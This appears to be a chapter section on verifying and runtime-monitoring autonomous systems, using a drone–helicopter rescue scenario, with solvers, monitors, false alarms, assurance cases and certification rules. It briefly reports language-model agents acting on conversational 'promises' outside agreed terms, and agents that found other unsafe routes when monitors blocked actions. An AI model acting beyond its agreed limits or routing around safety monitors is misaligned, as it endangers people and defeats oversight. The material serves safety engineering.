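A solver checks an agreement pattern only against the constraints it is given. None of the rescue mission's four constraints limits how long the helicopter may wait, so a grant that holds it outside the corridor all afternoon passes every check in this section. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) calls knowing which properties to specify one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. Hazard analysis helps find missing constraints, and so does showing the crew some of the strangest agreements the pattern permits and asking whether they would accept them.

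The assumptions can also be wrong. In cold weather, a detour might use 11 points of charge instead of 8, which would take the drone from 30% to 19%. Engineers can use the solver to find out how wrong an assumption can be before a constraint fails. One detour from 30% is safe if it uses no more than 10 points. Three detours from 46% are safe only if each uses no more than about 8.7 points, because the error repeats with every agreement. That limit is so close to the assumed 8 points that engineers should check the assumption with a flight test in winter.

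Agreement patterns alone are not enough when systems negotiate through language models, because free conversation can produce terms that the patterns have no fields for. A helicopter crew's software might offer to wait longer if the drone searches the eastern slope afterwards. The corridor grant has no field for that search, and the solver's calculation did not include the battery charge it would use.

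Designers can require that only a completed pattern creates commitments. The two sides may talk as they like, but they then fill in the pattern, software rejects any value outside the permitted range, and each side confirms the completed pattern rather than the conversation. If a term does not fit, they drop it or negotiate it under another pattern that engineers have checked.

A model may still act on what it said in the conversation. The drone could fly to the eastern slope because it "promised" to, even though that promise isn't on the form. To test for this, testers can have a partner offer such a favour before completing an ordinary grant. They can then compare the drone's later flight with one where the partner made no offer.

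## Monitoring agreements in the mission and renewing approval

Every proof made before launch depends on assumptions about the weather, the radio link, the sensors or the partners, and any of these may turn out to be false during the mission. For example, a solver can show that three detours starting from 46% charge are safe if each uses no more than 8.7 percentage points, but a cold battery may use 11. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that watches messages and behaviour during operation and reports or blocks violations of a stated rule.

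Assumptions are tempting because they make verification faster. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a cruise control program that took a model checker about 32 minutes to verify when the driver could do anything. The check took about eight minutes under the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once.

The researchers then removed a restriction that let the program override a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. The program was now wrong but still passed the faster check, which left out such drivers. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected the broken assumption and raised a warning. The researchers could generate both the monitor and the model checker's version of the driver from one formal description, so the monitor checked the same assumptions that the proof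 used.

### From a rule to a verdict

Monitoring is easier than model checking because a monitor checks only the sequence of events that actually happens. For example, it might check that the helicopter stays out of the corridor from the moment its crew grants a crossing until the drone has left.

1. Engineers write the rule in logic, and a program turns it into a small state machine.
2. During the mission, the monitor receives the relevant events, such as messages and position reports.
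3. Each event either moves the state machine to a new state or leaves it where it is.
4. The state determines the verdict. "Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because nothing that happens later can change them. "Undecided" means that the result still depends on what happens next.
5. If the verdict is "violated", the system logs it, alerts a person or switches to a safe default.

| Time | Normal crossing | Verdict | Early return | Verdict |
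|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The crew grants the crossing | Undecided | The crew grants the crossing | Undecided |
| 10:00:30 | The drone enters | Undecided | The drone enters | Undecided |
| 10:02:00 | The drone is still inside | Undecided | The helicopter enters | Violated |
| 10:02:40 | The drone leaves | Satisfied | The drone leaves | Violated |

In the early return, the monitor's verdict is correct but comes when both aircraft are already in the corridor. A drone in the middle, moving at 10 metres per second, needs 100 seconds to get out, and a helicopter at 40 metres per second covers 4 km in that time. To be useful, the monitor must warn the drone when the helicopter is still 4 km away and heading for the corridor, or 4.2 km if the monitor takes five seconds to react. Some of those warnings will be false, because the helicopter may turn away.

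*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. Applied to the charge that a detour uses, the list might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A detour uses at most 8 points of charge |
| Signal and update rate | Charge used per kilometre, measured every second |
| Threshold | The predicted use for a detour exceeds 8 points |
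| Response and deadline | The drone refuses new detours within one second |
| Authority | The coordinator decides when the drone may accept detours again |

Monitors can fail too, for example through outages, wrong thresholds, old data or so many alerts that people stop reading them. If the helicopter's position reports stop arriving, a badly designed monitor detects no violation and does nothing. The monitor should treat missing reports as a reason to switch to the safe default.

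### Messages, commitments and assumptions

A message monitor checks whether each message follows the protocol and the agreement pattern. Like the checking software for language-model negotiators, it can block an invalid message before delivery. But it cannot detect a drone that sends valid messages and then enters the corridor early.

A commitment monitor checks whether the parties are doing what they agreed to do. It needs the terms of the agreement and reliable position data. The survey drone can use the monitor to stop its own software from breaking an agreement, but it can only react when a partner breaks one.

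An assumption monitor watches conditions that nobody promised, such as the wind. If the headwind is 6 metres per second instead of the assumed maximum of 4, the drone can be 500 metres short of the exit when its 250-second slot ends, even though every message is correct and the drone is keeping its agreed airspeed. The monitor can detect the problem as soon as it measures the wind, ideally before the drone enters.

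### Rules that need a deadline

A monitor can detect a violation of a "never" rule as soon as it happens, such as when two aircraft that must never share a corridor are both in it. But the monitor can't confirm that the rule was kept until the mission ends, because the aircraft might still share the corridor later.

An "eventually" rule, by contrast, can be satisfied during a mission but not broken. If the drone must eventually land, landing satisfies the rule, but a drone still in the air after three hours has not broken it. Other rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", can be neither satisfied for good nor broken during a mission. A late answer may still come, and even if every request so far has been answered, the next one may not be.

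Adding a deadline solves this. If each request must receive an answer or lapse to a safe default within eight seconds, the monitor starts a timer for each request and reports a violation if neither has happened when the timer runs out. The deadline has to leave enough time to respond, so eight seconds is too long for a drone that has to start braking after six.

### When the safe default breaks a promise

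Dodging on its own may be a sensible default for a satellite, unless it has agreed to stay on course and another satellite has planned a manoeuvre around it. The same problem can arise in the rescue mission. The drone might agree to stay at 60 metres while the helicopter passes above it at 120 metres. If the drone's battery monitor then triggers its default, which is to climb to 120 metres and fly home, the drone protects its battery reserve but breaks the commitment that keeps the aircraft apart.

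Engineers can avoid this by making the default part of the agreement. They use the solver to check whether starting the default at any moment during the agreement could cause a collision, and reject the pattern if it could. Here the drone could fly home at 60 metres until the helicopter has passed. If the drone has to climb, and the crew needs 30 seconds to move away, the battery monitor must trigger at least 30 seconds before the climb.

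The drone should warn the crew that it is withdrawing, but the crew's safety cannot depend on that warning because it may not arrive over the link. The helicopter therefore needs its own monitor to detect when the drone has left its agreed height, and enough distance from the drone to react.

One fault may also trigger several defaults at once. If the radio fails, the drone might climb while the helicopter descends, even though either move alone would be safe. If three parties can each follow the agreement or use one of two defaults, there are 3³ = 27 combinations to check.

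*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides some evidence that defaults can be the weak point. Tsai and Hariri gave simulated cars faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. Their monitor predicted the effects of each command and replaced bad ones with a fallback that slowed the car and kept it in its lane. This raised mission success from about 44% to 73%. In all 30 failed runs, the fallback activated but was not enough, and 24 of those runs included a safety failure. Detection was late or missing in only nine. No partner was relying on the car's earlier plan, so the tests do not show how often a fallback would break an agreement.

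The Department of Defense gives a related example from the XQ-58A, an aircraft flown by a neural network. Hazard analysis found that the manoeuvre meant to pass control safely from the software to a person might be unsafe.

### Monitoring a robot arm

One case study in the 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues is a robot arm for catching space debris. The original study, *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, used monitors to check eight of the arm's 20 requirements. The study divided the verdict "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". For example, one requirement is that the gripper may close only near the planned grasping point. After the gripper closes, the verdict is "currently violated" until a position reading confirms that it is in the right place.

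To test the monitors, the researchers reduced the grip to about 40 newtons, below the required 100 to 180. The target slipped out, and the monitors correctly reported both the weak grip and the failed pull. The test covered only one fault, so it is weak evidence of how many others the monitors would catch. Because the monitors analysed log files after the experiment, the test also did not show how quickly they would raise a live alarm. In the log, the gripper lost the target right after the weak reading, which would have left little time to respond.

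Some earlier alarms came from mistakes in the requirements. The first version required exactly 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which the real gripper could not always reach. The researchers changed the requirement to a range based on experiments. This was reasonable, but a team that keeps loosening a rule until the alarms stop may remove the protection it provides, so changing a monitored rule should need the same approval as changing the system.

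### Delay, detection and false alarms

How quickly a monitor detects a problem depends on how large the problem is. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated a monitor that switches a system to a fallback when the system's failure rate seems to have risen. In each of 2,000 simulations, the system attempted 2,000 tasks, and its failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8% halfway through.

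When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every simulation, after an average of 55 tasks. When it rose to 8%, the monitor did so in only 45% of simulations, after an average of 490 tasks. For a drone that makes ten crossings a day, that delay is seven weeks, so gradual deterioration could go unnoticed for a whole season.

With the larger rise, monitoring cut the average number of failures from about 220 to 41 by moving about 945 tasks to the fallback. This is worthwhile only if using the fallback for one task does less than about a fifth as much harm as a failure. The choice is easy if the fallback is a short wait and the failure is a collision, but harder if waiting delays a rescue.

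Detecting more failures usually means accepting more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a software agent keeps repeating the same steps. When strict enough to give no false alarms on one set of coding tasks, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a monitor on an autonomous vehicle. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures that the vehicle's AI had not signalled, and its false-alarm rate in normal driving was at most 3.6%, with 95% confidence. The two missed failures exposed a gap in the monitor's rules. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%.

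Even a false-alarm rate of 3.6% may be too high if failures are rare. If one crossing in 1,000 goes wrong, a monitor at that limit would raise about 36 false alarms for each real one, and a crew might start to ignore it.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change after tuning. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by AI models, and one monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5% reached 26.5%. Timing was also a problem. For one of the robot models, an alarm at a random moment would come too late to help in about 73% of recoverable failures, and in one set of tests, chance could explain the monitor's timing.

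Blocking a language model's unsafe actions doesn't necessarily make a mission safe. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

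Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on only one or two narrow studies. The exact percentages from those studies may therefore not apply to a negotiating drone. Its testers should still count safely completed missions as well as blocked messages, because a drone whose monitor rejects an unsafe crossing time may keep proposing unsafe times until its battery runs low.

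### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use has to be specific, because a claim like "the survey drone is safe" is too vague to support. A team could instead argue that the drone is safe enough to cross one particular corridor, in headwinds of up to 4 metres per second, when its partners run named versions of their software.

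Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. They also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted crossing keeps the aircraft apart | Solver check | The wind is stronger than assumed |
| The negotiation can always finish | Check of the protocol diagram | The diagram leaves out lost messages |
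| The drone keeps its agreements | Flights with simulated partners | Real partners reply more slowly |
| The crew understands what it accepts | Simulator trials with flawed proposals | A new crew has less training |
| Monitors detect broken assumptions in time | Tests with injected faults | The monitor and the drone rely on the same faulty sensor |

The Department of Defense's guidebook says that no single test method can provide enough evidence for such a case. Its end-to-end process (section 5.1.1) starts with parts of the system and alternates between large batches of simulations, which explore many conditions cheaply, and a few realistic tests, which check the results. Testers choose conditions whose outcome they don't already know, because they learn little from a test that the system is certain to pass or fail. If the realistic tests disagree with the simulations, the testers repair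 the simulation and run it again. They then add more of the system and repeat the process.

According to the guidebook, a system with a validated runtime monitor needs less evidence about its decision-making software, because the monitor can intervene. This is reasonable if the monitor prevents enough failures. Suppose the drone would fail in one crossing in 1,000 without a monitor. A monitor that prevents 93.5% of failures, the detection rate in *Taming Silent Failures*, would reduce this to about one in 15,000. At about 79%, the lower end of that study's uncertainty range, the failure rate would be about one in 4,700. Both figures assume that every alarm comes in time and the fallback always works, which the driving and robot studies give reason to doubt.

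Combining different kinds of evidence is also difficult. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to calculate overall confidence from several verification techniques, or even how to be sure they checked the same property. For instance, the solver's check might concern the helicopter's true position, while the monitor receives only its reported position. Someone has to show that the difference is small enough.

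### Testing after approval

The guidebook also recommends testing autonomous systems after the customer has accepted them (section 5.3.6), because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The recommended methods include continuous monitoring, regular exercises in realistic and difficult conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. Such testing takes staff and money, and may disrupt normal operations.

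Waiting for accidents would reveal little. If the drone makes 2,400 crossings a year and one in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, the chance of seeing one in the first year is only about 21%. A year without a serious failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 800.

Smaller warning signs are more common. Suppose the safety filter had to correct the drone in 2 of 200 crossings in January and 12 of 200 in June. No aircraft has collided, but something has probably changed, and engineers can look for the cause. They can also add the new conditions to the simulations and update the assurance case.

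### When a partner's software changes

An update to the second operator's drone can invalidate evidence about the survey drone, even when the survey drone itself is unchanged. What the engineers need to recheck depends on what the update changed.

| Change to the other drone | Recheck | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| New bargaining strategy, same contract | Whether the drone meets its contract, and how often crossings are late | Proofs that rely only on the contract |
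| Replies within 12 seconds instead of 8 | Timers and every proof that assumes an 8-second limit | Proofs that do not depend on reply time |
| New type of proposal | The protocol, the agreement patterns and the crew's training | Tests of the survey drone's brakes and battery |
| New engine | Limits on speed and climb, and the separations based on them | The proof that the negotiation can finish |

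If an interface contract covers everything relevant to safety, testers can check a new version of a system against the contract in 30,000 trials instead of running 630,000 trials with all its possible partners.

When a partner platform's software is updated, earlier test results may no longer hold for behaviour the contract doesn't specify. For example, if the old version usually accepted the first proposal and the new one refuses twice, both may meet the contract, but the survey drone will wait longer and use more charge. Engineers should therefore update their simulated partner and rerun the tests that depend on how it usually responds.

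The Department of Defense recommends keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest, which it calls code isolation (section 5.2.6). Developers can then spend less time testing changes to the less critical parts. The second operator could separate its bargaining strategy from the software that enforces the contract. A new strategy would then need less testing, as long as it could not bypass the enforcement software.

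None of this helps if the survey drone isn't notified of the update. The drones could exchange version numbers before negotiating, and the survey drone could wait outside the corridor if it receives an unapproved one. *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* (Osman, 2008) proposes a more flexible check for software agents. Each agent shares a short list of relevant constraints, such as being unable to pay by credit card, and a model checker determines whether a planned interaction would work with those particular partners, without needing access to their code. The second operator's drone could declare that it cannot hover for more than three minutes, but the check would depend on that declaration being accurate.

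### What certification rules ask for

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, explain that regulators rely on standards for guidance on how to show compliance. They found that most standards at the time contained little or nothing about autonomy.

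ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, sets safety requirements for industrial robot systems that work alongside people and for their workplaces. It supplements ISO 10218, the general standard for industrial robots. Organisations revise such standards, so a manufacturer has to check which edition applies.

Farrell and colleagues describe how to turn this kind of requirement into a monitor. In a simulated warehouse, researchers monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker, using limits derived from standards for collaborative robots. Keeping that distance protects the worker, but the limits do not specify which agreements two robots may make with each other.

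US Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense's guidebook quotes, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts interact. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon covered by the review process before formal development and again before it enters service.

After initial operational testing, developers must test further changes to make sure critical safety features still work. The department's testing director can require additional tests for each new or revised operating state. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

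The military organisation that owns the system must also monitor for changes in the system's design or environment that call for more testing. The guidebook recommends applying these principles to autonomous systems other than weapons too. The directive's testing rules don't mention updates to a partner's software, but a negotiating system's partners are part of its environment. The owner therefore needs the other operators to agree to report updates before the next mission.
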